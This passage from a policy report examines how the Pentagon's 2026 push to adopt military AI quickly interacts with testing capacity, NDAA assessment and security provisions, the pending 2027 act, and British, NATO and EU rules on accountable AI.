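Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, similarly said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", Hegseth argues, so forces that wait will fight with tools that are months or years old. He wants to give operators new tools, gather their comments within days and release corrections faster than an enemy can adapt.

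Hegseth also said that obstacles to testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO in interviews that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, by which time the department is no longer buying innovation. An old model with known faults also isn't safe just because it was once tested.

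Even if newer models are generally better, a newer model may not be better at a particular task. A new language model may write better summaries on average but omit dates more often. An analyst who depends on those dates would be worse off, and might not discover the problem within days, because a missing date is usually easy to overlook.

Supporters of contracts that allow "any lawful use" can argue that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how its forces use lawful tools, and that a commander can't plan around software whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Such a contract could still list the uses for which the vendor has test evidence, since a lawful use may be untested. A commander would then know when a planned use falls outside that evidence.

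### The critics' case

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the argument for speed and call the removal of old barriers necessary and long overdue. They object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to judge what it buys. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the article's main proposals would help the Pentagon adopt AI more widely.

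They argue that the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks, which creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon also often can't train models on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. The number of companies cleared to supply leading AI models for its most secret networks rose from one to eight on 1 May 2026, without a matching increase in testers. The office for responsible AI began building clearer testing processes in the spring but then lost staff, and the independent test office was cut deeply, as described earlier.

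The policy has not fully delivered speed either. The priority projects in the January memorandum were due to hold their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. They add that security approval for a single system can still take 12 to 18 months. They propose speeding this up with provisional approvals, while keeping a separate test of whether the model does what its vendor claims.

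According to Kane and Chaudhry, the National Security Presidential Memorandum of June 2026 names assurance (making sure that AI is reliable and controllable) as one of its four pillars but doesn't assign the work to any office or fund it. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it may use their technology. They are alarmed that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose vendors that set fewer limits while it can't verify the products itself.

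A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of staff is more of an obstacle than the 30-day aim. Ten testers could finish the earlier 750-hour test of 3,000 cases in about two weeks. If eight vendors each released four models a year, testing one use of each model would take 24,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time. Testing 20 different uses would take about 300 people, which is many times the present staff of the independent test office but a tiny fraction of the department's three million personnel. The calculation assumes that somebody has already prepared the test cases and kept them hidden from the vendors, which is a large job.

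### Assessment duties in the 2026 defence act

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute, so duties that Congress writes into law are harder to remove than those in Pentagon policy. The annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

The most relevant is section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It is the source of the assessment framework mentioned earlier. A team drawn from several offices must write the framework, which has to include requirements for documenting how developers built a model. It must also allow the Pentagon to reuse assessments by other government departments. The deadlines are spread over a year and a half:

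| Deadline | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for each field of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

By then, a vendor that released a model every three months would have released about eight since the act became law. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), points out that Congress also set no minimum level of performance. The Pentagon could therefore meet its duty with a framework that accepts weak results.

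A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions, such as a link to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. Maven, with over 100,000 users, should easily meet the user threshold. A specialist tool with 40 users might not, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will have few users. The separate tool that held the 2019 note on Minab may also have had too few users to qualify, though its number of users isn't public. Because the framework concerns models, the Pentagon could assess every model in Maven without checking how old Maven's target records are.

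Kane and Chaudhry say that by August 2026 the Pentagon hadn't set up three bodies the act required: the assessment team, a task force on safe environments for experimenting with AI, and a high-level committee on AI governance. They may be right, but this is hard to confirm. Basumallik and colleagues found nothing public by the end of June to show whether the committee existed, and noted that the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. The Pentagon does have to brief the defence committees within 30 days of setting up the assessment team, so members of Congress can find out whether that team exists.

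Section 1513, the provision that most directly affects contracts, requires a security framework for AI and requires the Pentagon to apply it to contractors through its purchasing regulations or in a similar way. The framework must cover threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. It must also balance those threats against the drawbacks of slowing development. Such security terms could protect a database from an intruder, but they wouldn't prevent errors such as a record that an analyst forgot to update.

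Section 1532 of the act bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, give its reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last. The Pentagon doesn't have to report again if the waiver runs longer than expected.

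Lawfare reports that each intelligence agency must track the effectiveness and safety of the AI it buys or builds, and that the intelligence community must set testing standards for common uses of AI based on their risk. NGA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both belong to that community, so these rules could apply to Maven's image models and the software used with the target database.

### The unfinished 2027 act

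Congress was still working on the act for fiscal year 2027 in early December 2026. Some drafts would fill gaps in the table of clauses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require covered systems to let people supervise them, intervene and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include errors that reviewers caught in time. The final text's definition of covered systems would determine whether these requirements apply to a decision-support system such as Maven.

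The draft relies heavily on the independent test office to make sure that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version is less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year, with procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force. It would not identify who is responsible for the database behind a decision to fire. A proposal from the House Armed Services Committee would also create a central list of test facilities and regional testing hubs, which might ease the shortage of places to test.

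Both versions would give the services more power to repair their own equipment. The dispute over repair is an older form of the one over data rights. The committee's chairman doubted that major reforms would make it into the final act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned that disputes over spending and Iran made the act's future uncertain. In early December, people familiar with the talks expected the final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress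 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The logging and incident clauses remain proposals until both chambers pass the act and the president signs it.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain puts more weight on making named people accountable. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, issued in November 2024, requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and keep reviewing them while a system is in use, and riskier projects need more senior approval.

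Hegseth's memorandum also calls for "single accountable leaders" for its seven priority projects, but their monthly reports focus on progress and speed. The British officers have a broader duty, but each covers a whole organisation, so every database still needs its own owner. The British publication is internal policy, so it binds a vendor only where the ministry writes its requirements into a contract. There seems to be no public count of projects that have completed or failed their assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules change what the ministry buys.

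In February 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and governments show that their AI projects meet the alliance's principles for responsible use. The board aimed to finish by the end of that year, but a finished public standard is still hard to find. A common certificate could save 32 member states from repeating the same checks. However, it would need to state the model's version and the test conditions, and a certificate for responsible design would provide little evidence of whether a detector works in snow.

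The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The exemption covers only exclusive use, so if a company sells the same image detector to an army and a civilian border agency, the civilian use can still fall under the act.

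The act's requirements for high-risk civilian systems cover much of what a careful military buyer would want, including training data quality, automatic logs, human oversight and stated levels of accuracy. A defence ministry could copy them into its own contracts. Vendors that also sell high-risk products to civilian customers will have to meet them anyway, so their extra costs should be modest.
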